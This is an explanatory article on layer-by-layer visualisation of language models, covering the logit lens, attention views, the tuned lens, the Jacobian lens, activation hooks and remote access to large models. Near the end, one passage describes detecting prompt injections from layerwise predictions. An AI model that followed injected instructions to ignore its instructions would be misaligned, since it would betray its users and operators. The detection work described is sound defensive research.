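# Layer-by-layer visualisation of large and instruction-tuned language models

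## What layer-by-layer views show and what changes with model size

Layer-by-layer visualisation is a set of methods for inspecting what a language model computes between the input text and the prediction. Most of these methods produce one of two kinds of picture. One shows the numbers the model holds after each layer as a list of words, and the other shows which earlier words each part of a layer reads from. Researchers developed both on small models, chiefly GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They now apply them to models with dozens of layers and thousands of attention heads, and most of these models have also been trained for conversation. The pictures are easy to make and fairly easy to read for a small model and a short sentence, but they are hard to make and hard to read for a large chat model.

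### From text to prediction

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Rare words take several tokens each. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool that shows layer-by-layer views to non-experts, gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

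The model looks up a vector for each token (768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an adjustment and adds it:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state, the vector at one token position after layer $l$, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. The residual stream is the running sum at that position.

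After the last layer, $L$, come two more steps. The final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size; LLaMA-2's version divides it by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, with one row per vocabulary token, then turns the result into a score for every token, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

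$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L))$$

The model makes this prediction at every position in the text, not only at the end. To write a sentence, it appends one token at a time and runs again after each. Lincroft and colleagues found that this confused newcomers. In the pictures below, the entries above each token are predictions for the token that follows it.

### The logit lens

All the hidden states in the stack have the same length, so the final two steps also work on an earlier one:

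$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l))$$

This is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. It is the simplest token projection, the general name for any method that turns an intermediate hidden state into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. At the last layer it reproduces the model's output exactly. At an earlier layer it gives the prediction that would result if the remaining layers added nothing. It needs no training. (nostalgebraist's first plots applied the normalisation without its learned weights, a detail worth checking when two tools disagree.)

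The original demonstration ran the largest GPT-2, with 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, which contains the words "an autoregressive language model with 175 billion parameters". GPT-2's tokeniser splits "autoregressive" after "aut". At the position of "aut", the top token in some intermediate layers is "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", a word from neuroscience. In later layers, the top token is "oregressive", the correct ending. After "an", the early candidates include "enormous" and "massive", which are wrong but fit the grammar and the subject.

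At the position of "175", the top token is "million" for some layers and a comma at the final layer, while the actual next token in the text is "billion". So the readings converge on the model's final prediction, whether or not it is correct.

The standard display is a grid with token positions along one axis and layers along the other. Each cell shows the top token, and its colour represents a number such as that token's logit or probability. nostalgebraist put layers on the vertical axis and outlined the cells whose top token already matched the final layer's. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) uses the same layout for a Llama model continuing a French sentence, while Lincroft and colleagues use rows for positions and columns for layers.

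From the first layer to the last, a column of GPT-2's grid usually starts with unrelated tokens, moves to words of the right part of speech or register, and then approaches the final prediction, often well before the last layer. Some of these phases can be missing. When nostalgebraist gave the model a passage that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers, even though the model could have copied it from earlier in the prompt.

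The grid also shows only the top token from a distribution over 50,257 tokens, so nostalgebraist made a second plot showing how each layer ranks the model's final prediction. In most cases that token was already near the top by the middle layers. Input tokens almost never appear in the grid, even in early layers. nostalgebraist first concluded that the model discards its input immediately, then softened this after readers suggested measuring it differently. The input token often keeps a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is too low to appear in a top-token display but high for a vocabulary of that size.

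### Attention patterns

The logit lens shows what a position holds but not where it came from. Attention views address the second matter. Each layer's attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned weights. For every position a head computes a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$, and compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at $i$ and all earlier positions:

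$$\alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_1}{\sqrt{d}}, \ldots, \frac{q_i \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of these vectors. The results are positive weights that sum to one. The weights for all positions together form the head's attention pattern, a triangle of numbers, since no position can read from a later one.

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented BertViz, the tool that set the format for drawing attention weights. Its head view prints the text in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right, with thicker lines for larger weights. On the text "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", one head of GPT-2 small links every word to the word before it, and another spreads its weight about evenly over all the earlier text. Vig also found a head that links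 pronouns to people. After a sentence about a doctor and a nurse, "She" gives most of its weight to "nurse", while "He" gives more to "doctor", which suggested a place to look for gender bias.

The model view shows a thumbnail of every head's drawing in a table, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. A user scans the thumbnails for shapes and clicks on one to enlarge it. In a companion paper, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, Vig (2019) used this view on GPT-2 small and noticed that many heads put all their weight on the first token, whatever it was, a pattern now called an attention sink.

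Neither view shows what information moves along a line. A head's output is a sum of value vectors weighted by attention, so a token with a thick line but a tiny value vector contributes very little. Vig already warned that attention might explain individual predictions poorly.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

GPT-2 is a base model, trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes both stages for Meta's open-weight family. Meta trained the base models on 2 trillion tokens of public data, then made Llama 2-Chat from them by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model towards answers that people prefer.

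Instruction-tuned models take input in a chat template, which uses fixed marker tokens to separate the user's turns from the assistant's. *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the parts of the template for LLaMA-2's chat versions: tags around the request and any standing instructions, tokens for the beginning and end of a sequence, and specific spaces and line breaks. Users normally don't see these markers, but each one takes up positions in the grid.

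Chat training does not change the architecture. A configuration file on Hugging Face, derived from the 70-billion-parameter chat model, lists the same number of layers, number of attention heads and width as the base model has. The same layer-by-layer views therefore work on both models.

### How much there is to draw

The four models below range from GPT-2 small to GLM-5, an open-weight model from 2026. GPT-2 small's dimensions are the defaults in the Hugging Face documentation. LLaMA-2-70B's come from a configuration file on Hugging Face that a later fine-tune inherited from Meta's base model. GPT-3's come from OpenAI's paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GLM-5's come from its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), and match a copy of the configuration file on Hugging Face. Total heads are layers multiplied by heads per layer.

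| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Hidden width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (2019) | 12 | 12 | 144 | 768 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 96 | 96 | 9,216 | 12,288 |
| LLaMA-2-70B (2023) | 80 | 64 | 5,120 | 8,192 |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 78 | 64 | 4,992 | 6,144 |

The big increase in the number of layers and heads came early, so a layer-by-layer grid for a 2026 model is about as tall as one for a 2020 model. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as LLaMA-2-70B, but slightly fewer layers and heads. Its predecessor, GLM-4.5, had 92 layers of 96 heads with less than half the parameters. Much of GLM-5's extra size is in the feed-forward parts. Most of its layers have 256 alternative feed-forward networks ("experts") and send each token to only a few of them.

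Text length is what has kept growing. LLaMA-2 accepts 4,096 tokens, and GLM-5's configuration allows 202,752.

Some recent models also fit the older layer-by-layer views less well. In Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), attention in three of every four layers reaches back only 2,048 tokens. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 93 layers, but 69 of them use a form of linear attention, which carries a compressed summary forward and computes no softmax weights over individual tokens, so only the other 24 have the usual kind of attention pattern. Kimi K3 also changes the residual stream. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), it groups its layers into eight blocks and uses learned weights to choose among the summaries of earlier blocks, so the plain running sum described above is only an approximation for this model.

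LLaMA-2 and GPT-3 are older models that are no longer chosen for their abilities, but they remain the usual reference points for practical reasons. Meta released LLaMA-2 in matching base and chat versions at three sizes, which makes it convenient for studying what chat training changes. Some newer models also have the same shape as its largest version, with 80 layers of 64 heads. These include Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, two of the six models in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026).

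GPT-3 has nearly the same design as GPT-2, except that its layers alternate between full attention and sparse, local attention. OpenAI trained it in eight sizes, the smallest of which has the same 12 layers, 12 heads and width of 768 as GPT-2 small. This makes GPT-3 the natural model for testing how size alone affects layerwise structure, but outsiders cannot run the test because OpenAI published the dimensions without releasing the weights.

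### Three difficulties

Large models running on long texts produce too much data to display in full. With one cell per layer and token, a 20-token prompt in GPT-2 small fills 12 × 20 = 240 cells, which fit on a page, while a 2,048-token chat in LLaMA-2-70B fills 80 × 2,048 = 163,840. The number of attention weights grows faster, because each head has $n(n+1)/2$ weights for a text of $n$ tokens. Over all heads, that is about 30,000 weights in the small case and about 10.7 billion in the large one.

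Somebody has to choose what a layer-by-layer view shows, and with a large model that choice leaves out nearly everything. Even early on, nostalgebraist split 20 tokens over two plots and skipped every other intermediate layer. Vig's printed model view of GPT-2 small leaves out half the layers and half the heads, so it shows 36 of 144 thumbnails. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran with 13 philosophy graduate students, one participant used a model with only 8 billion parameters and still produced more logit-lens graphs than they could look at.

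The projection may not fit the model, because training never requires an intermediate hidden state to make sense under the final unembedding matrix. nostalgebraist pointed out that a network could rotate its vectors at every layer, compute the same outputs as GPT-2, and yield only gibberish under the logit lens. Each layer adds a small adjustment to a running sum, which makes such rotations less likely but does not rule them out. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, treats early-layer readings as poorly calibrated for this reason and restricts its analysis to the last ten layers.

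*MicroLens* (2026) tested Gemma-3-4B-it, a small instruction-tuned model, on questions that require going from a US city to its state and then to the state's capital. At the city token, the logit lens places the state among its top five words only from about layer 22. The Jacobian lens, a projection that corrects for what later layers typically do to the vector, does so from about layer 7. Someone using only the logit lens would therefore place this step about fifteen layers too late.

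Chat training changes where to look for a model's answer in a layer-by-layer view. For a base model given "The capital of France is", "Paris" should appear in the column above "is", because that position predicts the next word. When a chat model is asked the same thing as a question, the prediction that starts its reply appears above the last marker of the chat template, a token with no content of its own. The reply may well begin with "The", so "Paris" need not be the top token at any position in the prompt, even when the model goes on to answer correctly.

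## Getting hidden states and attention weights out of large or closed models

In ordinary use, a language model computes its hidden states and attention weights, uses them for the next step and discards them. To draw a layer-by-layer view, someone has to save them while the model runs, which requires a copy of the model's weights and control over the program that runs it. Outsiders have neither for closed models such as GPT-3, so they can't save these values. With open models, the obstacles are mostly size and small coding errors.

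### One forward pass with hooks

The first step is to load the weights. The documentation for Hugging Face's Transformers, the library that most of the tools below are built on, links to the original base and chat versions of LLaMA-2. At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter version takes about 140 GB, so it needs at least two GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

The second step is to attach hooks. A hook is a function that PyTorch, the library underneath Transformers, runs whenever a chosen part of the network produces output, which the hook can then copy. The code for LLaMA-2-7B in *Foundation Model Engineering* attaches one hook to each layer, runs the model once with gradient tracking off, and removes the hooks so they don't keep filling memory. It then applies the logit lens to each saved vector.

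One forward pass covers a whole text, because the model processes all positions in parallel. To inspect a chat model's reply, researchers can generate it first, then run the prompt and reply together with the hooks attached. No position can attend to a later one, so the hidden states match those computed during generation, apart from rounding.

### Newer model families

The code is short, but code written for one model family often fails on another. The simplest reason is that the same parts have different names (Dumas, 2025, *nnterp*). For example, the list of layers is `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in LLaMA.

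The format of a layer's output can change too. Before version 4.54 of Transformers, Llama and Qwen layers returned a tuple whose first item was the hidden states. They now return the hidden states directly, so old code that takes the first item gets only the hidden states for the first text in the batch, usually without an error message. Dumas writes that this silently broke many experiments.

His library, nnterp, gives the parts uniform names across more than 50 model variants. It also tests each model on loading, checking, for example, that outputs have the expected shape and that attention weights sum to one. TransformerLens, an older library, gets uniform names by rewriting each architecture from scratch, which takes manual work for every new model family and can give slightly different results from the original model.

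Existing logit lens tools covered only GPT-2 and early Llama models, so Wang (2025) built *LogitLens4LLMs* to support Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1. The toolkit wraps the parts of each layer and saves four values: the attention output $a_l$, the running sum after attention $h_{l-1} + a_l$, the feed-forward output $m_l$ and the layer's final output $h_l$. Users can then see whether a word came from the attention step or the feed-forward step. The toolkit also draws the heatmap and processes prompts in batches.

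Wang gives no measurements, so the claim of low overhead is untested. The paper's only example plot comes from LLaMA-2-7B, not from either new family. Its equation for a layer also omits the incoming hidden state, so anyone reimplementing the tool should work from the model's code.

### What to keep

A hook can save far more data than a picture needs. The table shows how much data is saved for one text of 2,048 tokens in LLaMA-2-70B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The first three rows assume 16-bit (two-byte) numbers. The last row assumes eight bytes per entry, four for the token's ID and four for its score.

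| What to store | Number of entries | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 80 × 2,048 × 8,192 | 2.7 GB |
| All attention patterns | 80 × 64 × 2,048 × 2,048 | 43 GB |
| Scores for the full vocabulary | 80 × 2,048 × 32,000 | 10.5 GB |
| Ten best tokens per cell | 80 × 2,048 × 10 | 13 MB |

The attention figure includes the zeros that fill nearly half of each square matrix, for positions that a token cannot read, because the software stores the whole matrix. Attention storage also grows with the square of the text's length. At LLaMA-2's limit of 4,096 tokens, the hidden states double to 5.4 GB, while the attention patterns quadruple to 172 GB.

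Full vocabulary scores are not worth storing, since they take four times the space of the hidden states that produce them. It is better to project one layer at a time, which needs about 130 MB of working memory, and keep only the ten highest-scoring tokens. This loses the scores of all lower-ranked tokens. If a plot will show how each layer ranks the model's final prediction, that rank can be saved during the same run. Keeping the hidden states as well allows other scores to be recomputed later. This is practical for a single text, but the hidden states for a thousand texts take up 2.7 TB.

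### Attention weights and fast kernels

A model may run normally and still return no attention weights, depending on how it computes attention. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* lists several methods. The basic one, eager, writes the full matrix of weights to memory. Faster methods such as FlashAttention-2 split the computation into tiles small enough to fit in the GPU's fast on-chip memory. For each tile, they compute the weights, multiply them by the value vectors and add the result to a running total. The layer's output is the same up to rounding, but the full matrix is never stored, so a hook cannot copy it.

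The easy solution is to switch to eager mode, which Transformers allows without reloading the model. This is slower, and the attention matrices for a long text may not fit in memory. In that case, it is possible to save only part of each pattern as the model computes it. At 2,048 tokens, one head's full pattern takes 8.4 MB, while the last position's weights across all 5,120 heads take 21 MB and are often enough to answer a question about the next token.

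Another way is to keep the fast method and recompute the patterns for chosen heads afterwards from the hidden state that enters each layer. This involves applying that layer's input normalisation, multiplying by the head's query and key matrices, applying the rotation that LLaMA uses to encode positions, masking the later positions and taking the softmax. In LLaMA-2-70B, eight heads share each set of keys, which makes it easy to pair a head with the wrong keys. Comparing one recomputed head with eager mode on a short text first can catch this mistake.

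### Models too large to load

Llama-3.1-405B takes about 810 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, so it needs at least eleven 80 GB GPUs. Few research groups have that many available. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%.

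NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) are designed to close this gap. NNsight is a Python library that replaces hand-written hooks. The user refers to a model's layers inside a marked block of code and labels the values to keep. When the block ends, NNsight turns the code into a graph of operations and inserts it into the model's own computation. With the setting `remote=True`, it sends the graph to NDIF, a service that keeps large models loaded and shares them among many users.

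Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed local and remote runs of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, at sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On their own machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. Remote runs skipped loading but added a roughly constant communication delay, so they were faster from about 3 billion parameters upwards.

A layer-by-layer view should compute the projection and select the ten highest-scoring tokens inside the block, so that only megabytes of data are sent back.

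The service is now in general use. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B and gpt-oss-20B among its models and offers to load others on demand. NDIF's *Get Started* also lists DeepSeek-R1 models and offers a free access key. *Get Started* describes all models as open for public use, but NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the publicly funded hardware to education and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. People elsewhere can still run NNsight on their own machines, and those who don't write code can use a browser version, Workbench.

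Groups with their own cluster can use the faster *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin for vLLM, software that runs models at high speed. In its developers' test, saving one layer's hidden states from a 30-billion-parameter model was 8.1 times faster than with Transformers and 44.8 times faster than with TransformerLens. The developers had tuned the plugin for the cluster they tested it on, so other users may gain less. The plugin also runs on the largest open models, including GLM-5 on five machines and the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 on four. It reads only the residual stream, so attention patterns need the recomputation described above.

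### Errors and the last-layer check

A faulty logit lens still prints a grid of plausible words, so reading the grid may not reveal the fault. The basic check is to project the last layer's hidden state at every position and compare the scores with those the model returns. The top tokens should match, except for near-ties, and the scores should agree to within rounding error.

Small differences between equivalent calculations are normal in 16-bit arithmetic, but a gap of several whole units is a bug. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) computed the difference between two tokens' scores in two equivalent ways at all 24 layers of a small Qwen model, and the results differed by up to 0.096.

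The most common bug is leaving out the final normalisation. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for its version of the lens that applies the output matrix directly to the hidden state, without normalising it first. Copying this formula literally into code for LLaMA would give wrong results at every layer, including the last. The tokens can be ranked in the wrong order because the code skips the multiplication by the normalisation's learned weights. Skipping the division by the vector's magnitude doesn't affect the ranking, but it makes the probabilities depend on that magnitude, so a colour scale based on them partly shows magnitude instead of confidence.

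Normalising twice usually affects only the last row. In *Last layer hidden state*, a question on Hugging Face's forum, a GPT-2 user asks whether the final entry in the library's list of hidden states is taken before or after the final normalisation. In both GPT-2 and LLaMA, it is taken after, while all the other entries are taken before. A loop that normalises every entry therefore normalises the last one twice, which in LLaMA amounts to squaring each learned weight. When this happens, the last row fails the check while the rows above it look fine. A hook on the last layer returns the vector before normalisation, so code that uses one should normalise that vector once.

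The same forum question shows how layer numbers can be off by one. The list has 13 entries for GPT-2's 12 layers because entry 0 is the embedding, the vector the model looks up before any layer has run. With hooks, entry 0 is usually the first layer's output. Two tools can therefore show identical rows under different numbers, and both will pass the last-layer check. You can find out which convention a tool uses by changing an earlier word, keeping the number of tokens the same, and comparing entry 0 at a later position. It will stay exactly the same if it is the embedding and almost always change if it is the first layer's output.

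The check also does not detect the effects of quantisation, which rounds weights to fewer bits. At four bits per weight, LLaMA-2-70B shrinks to about 35 GB and fits on one GPU. The projection will still reproduce the model's output, since both come from the same rounded weights, but the visualisation describes a slightly different model from the published one. Two tokens with nearly equal scores may swap ranks, and the layer at which a word first appears may move. Comparing a few prompts with a 16-bit run, perhaps a remote one, shows how large the effect is. This matters especially for the largest models, which may be run quantised, as in the GLM-5 run with *vLLM-Lens*, which used 8-bit weights.

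### Closed models

These methods don't work for GPT-3 because nobody outside OpenAI has the weights, and without them nobody can attach a hook. The model's interface returns text and at most the log-probabilities of a few likely next tokens. Those are computed from the last layer's output and are not enough to determine the hidden state there, let alone at the 95 layers before it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that NNsight and NDIF don't help either, but argue that companies could offer the same kind of access without giving away their weights.

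That leaves two substitutes. The first is the developer's own published results on a model's internals, such as Anthropic's Jacobian lens results for its Claude models. Outsiders can read these results but cannot rerun them or choose the prompts. The second is an open model of similar design, such as OPT, which Meta trained as an open counterpart to GPT-3 at similar sizes. A similar design does not guarantee similar internal workings, and Chlenski and colleagues set out to measure how similar those workings are.

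### When an open model can stand in for a closed one

They compared eleven models from four families: Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini. They had full access to five of them, four sizes of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1-8B. They reached the other six, including GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llamas, only through interfaces that return log-probabilities. The main test used 3,270 true-or-false questions, each about a short passage. For each question they computed the log-odds of the answer:

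$$\ell = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}) = z \cdot (u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}})$$

Here $z$ is the last hidden state after normalisation, and each $u$ is a token's row in the unembedding matrix. The subtraction cancels the softmax's normalising constant, so two log-probabilities from a closed model are enough to measure how far its last hidden state points towards "true".

They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in $\ell$, which measures how much the answer depended on that sentence. Agreement between two models is $r^2$, the share of variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. These are the medians over pairs of models:

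| What they compared | Open with open | Open with closed |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | 0.650 | 0.669 |
| Effect of deleting each sentence | 0.399 | 0.404 |
| Average attention to each sentence | 0.904 | not measurable |
| One model's attention with the other's deletion effects | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Models that give similar answers often rely on different sentences. Across all pairs, the median deletion agreement was 0.451, compared with 0.175 for shuffled data and at least 0.913 for repeated runs, so the method could have detected much higher agreement. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered the median to 0.168.

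Part of the gap between the first two rows arises because two models that both get most answers right will have correlated log-odds. Among questions whose correct answer is "true", the two kinds of agreement are 0.498 and 0.428, and among those whose correct answer is "false", they are 0.407 and 0.429. High agreement on answers is therefore weak evidence that a model is a good stand-in, but these figures don't establish that models generally agree on answers and disagree on reasons.

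The attention rows are the most problematic for anyone who visualises attention patterns. The open models attend to nearly the same sentences, but their attention predicts almost nothing about which sentences matter to another model's answer. An open model's attention pattern might well look like GPT-4o's, which we can't see, and still not explain GPT-4o's answer.

Chlenski and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the five open models at matching relative depths. The models' agreement on both log-odds and deletion effects started low and rose about halfway through the layers. The early rows of a stand-in model's logit-lens grid are therefore the least likely to carry over to another model, even an open one.

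Some prompts transfer much better than average. The best open stand-in for GPT-4o was Qwen 2.5-14B. On the one-third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the most influential passage sentence was the same for both models 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% when picking a sentence by word overlap. On the remaining prompts, the two models matched 47% of the time. Users can compute this support from the open model alone, so they can use it to choose prompts in advance. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify which prompts would transfer well.

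If a closed model returns log-probabilities, users can repeat the deletion test on their own prompts before trusting a stand-in. This takes one query per prompt and one more per deleted sentence. The study covered only questions with a fixed set of answers, not open-ended text. It did not include GPT-3, nor did it include Claude or the GPT-5 family, whose interfaces return no log-probabilities.

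## Choosing a token projection for a deep model

Three token projections are in common use, and they differ only in what they do to the hidden state before the model's own final steps:

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l))$$

The logit lens leaves the vector as it is, so $A_l$ is the identity matrix $I$ and $b_l$ is zero. The tuned lens trains $A_l$ and $b_l$ to predict the model's output. The Jacobian lens uses an average derivative as $A_l$ and has no $b_l$. In the last few layers all three give nearly the same tokens. In the middle of a deep model they can give very different tokens, so anyone who publishes a grid should state which projection produced it.

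### Why the logit lens fails in early and middle layers

The final hidden state is an earlier one plus everything that the later layers added:

$$h_L = h_l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

The logit lens drops the sum on the right. This does little harm near the top of the stack, because few additions remain, but it causes two kinds of error lower down.

First, the later layers may add roughly the same vector whatever the text is. The unembedding matrix would then work properly only when that vector is present, and the logit lens leaves it out.

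The other error is a mismatch of coordinates, as in nostalgebraist's example of a network that rotates its vectors at every layer. Suppose a middle layer records that the answer is Paris by adding a vector in some direction $u$ to the hidden state. The unembedding matrix scores "Paris" by comparing the hidden state with its row for "Paris", which may point in a different direction. A later layer can detect $u$ and add the row's direction to the hidden state, so the model still answers correctly. But at the middle layer, the logit lens compares the hidden state with that row, finds no match and prints whichever tokens score highest.

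*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) documents both problems in models released after GPT-2. The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even in an extended version that first runs the hidden state through the model's last layer. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token.

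They also measured how biased the readings are. For each vocabulary token $v$, they averaged its probability over a large sample of text, once in the model's final output, $p(v)$, and once in the lens at layer $l$, $q_l(v)$. They then computed the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_l) = \sum_v p(v) \log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q_l(v)}$$

For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was 4 to 5 bits, which means the lens gave a typical token roughly a sixteenth to a thirty-second of the average probability that the model gave it. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes, differ by only 0.0068 bits. With a bias this large, a change from one row of the grid to the next may only be the bias shrinking, and it would be wrong to interpret it as the model revising its prediction.

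The coordinates also drift from layer to layer. In Pythia 12B, the further apart two layers were, the less similar were the covariance matrices of their hidden states, which record how the entries vary together. Belrose and colleagues could see this gradual drift only after they removed from the comparison two entries with very large variance, which appear at layer 4.

### Shared and separate embeddings

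One argument for the logit lens holds for GPT-2 but not for LLaMA-2. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to look up the vector of each input token and to score the output tokens. The vector that enters the first layer for "Paris" is therefore the row that scores "Paris" at the end, plus position information. Projecting it with the logit lens will usually return "Paris", since a vector tends to match itself best. Because the stack begins and ends in the same coordinates, it is plausible that the layers in between use them too.

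LLaMA-2 learns separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Its input vector for "Paris" need not resemble its output row for "Paris", so the logit lens has no guaranteed meaning in the earliest layers. The remaining justification for using it is that the last layers add small adjustments to a vector that the unembedding matrix is about to score. This justification gets weaker the further a layer is from the output, and LLaMA-2-70B has 80 layers.

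Gibberish in an early row for LLaMA-2 is therefore not evidence that the early layers compute nothing of interest, and the input token can be missing from the row even if the model hasn't discarded it. Comparing the hidden state with the rows of the input matrix is a better way to measure how much of the input token is left.

The logit lens can be unreliable even when a model uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens. GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT all share the matrix this way, and the lens works poorly on all three. Sharing probably explains why the lens fails on BLOOM and OPT by repeating input tokens. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens don't depend on sharing, because both fit their maps to the output end of the model.

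### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct both errors. The vector $b_l$ replaces the constant that the later layers would have added, and the matrix $A_l$ converts the coordinates of layer $l$ to those of the last layer. Together they form an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a fixed offset.

Training leaves the model's own weights alone. It starts with $A_l = I$ and $b_l = 0$, so an untrained tuned lens is exactly the logit lens. It then runs text through the model and adjusts the map for each layer to reduce

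$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(p_L\,\|\,p_l)\right]$$

where $p_L$ is the model's final distribution at a position, $p_l$ is the lens's distribution at the same position, and the average runs over all positions in the training text. The target is the model's own output and not the word that really came next in the text. A lens trained on real next words would have an incentive to learn things about language that the model itself had missed.

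They trained the maps on held-out text from each model's own pretraining mix where they could get it, and on the Pile, a public collection, for GPT-2 and BLOOM. Training took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in total. They report that a full set of maps takes less than an hour to train on eight A40 GPUs, though the largest model they studied had 20 billion parameters.

For LLaMA-2-70B, each map's matrix has 8,192 × 8,192 entries, about 67 million, so the 80 layers together need about 5.4 billion parameters, or 10.7 GB at two bytes each. Training in 32-bit numbers, with room for gradients and momentum, takes about 64 GB on top of the model itself. The maps don't depend on one another, so it is possible to train a few at a time. Learning a new unembedding matrix for every layer would require about 21 billion parameters, and Belrose and colleagues found that this alternative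 trained more slowly and often ended with poorer predictions.

The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth in the Pythia family and in GPT-NeoX-20B, with much less bias. It also gave readable predictions for GPT-Neo and BLOOM. These results document where the logit lens failed and provide evidence that a learned map can correct those failures. However, the models date from 2019 to 2023 and none is as deep as LLaMA-2-70B, so the results don't show how well the correction works at 80 layers.

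A lens trained on a base model may also work for its chat version. Belrose and colleagues copied the lens's maps from LLaMA-13B to Vicuna-13B, a chat model made from it, and kept Vicuna's own unembedding matrix. On a set of conversations, the copied lens did about as well as one trained on Vicuna directly. On general web text, it was at most 0.3 bits per byte worse. Reusing a lens this way saves a lot of work for a family like LLaMA-2, which has a base and a chat version of each size.

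The choice of lens matters most in plots that show when a prediction forms. A common measure is the settling layer, the earliest layer from which the top projected token stays equal to the model's final prediction. Belrose and colleagues tested this measure on Pythia 12B by checking whether questions whose predictions settle late are also learned late in training, as one might expect of hard questions. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 reported tasks and higher than with the logit lens on eight. On a task about duplicate questions, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens, so a reader relying on the logit lens would have drawn the opposite conclusion about which questions are hard.

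"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also uses the sequence of predictions across layers to detect prompt injections, which are messages that tell a model to ignore its instructions. A detector based on the tuned lens was nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, and the logit lens did worse on most. But a detector that used the raw hidden states of one middle layer, without projecting them to tokens, did at least as well as the tuned lens on eight of the nine. This suggests that an automatic detector may not need a token projection, which is meant for people to read.

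### The Jacobian lens

A projection can predict a model's output well without showing how the model produces it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore built a projection from the effect a hidden state has on later output (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

Suppose someone changes the hidden state $h_{l,t}$, at layer $l$ and position $t$, by a tiny amount and lets the rest of the model run. The final hidden states at position $t$ and at all later positions will shift a little. The Jacobian matrix $\partial h_{L,t'} / \partial h_{l,t}$ collects these shifts. The number in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in entry $i$ of the final state at position $t'$ per unit of change in entry $j$ of $h_{l,t}$. The lens uses the average of these matrices:

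$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

The procedure is as follows:

1. Take 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, from material similar to the pretraining data.
2. Run each text through the model and keep the hidden states.
3. For each entry of the final hidden state, run one backward pass, the gradient calculation that training also uses. This produces one row of the matrix for every layer at once.
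4. Average over positions and texts, which leaves one square matrix per layer.
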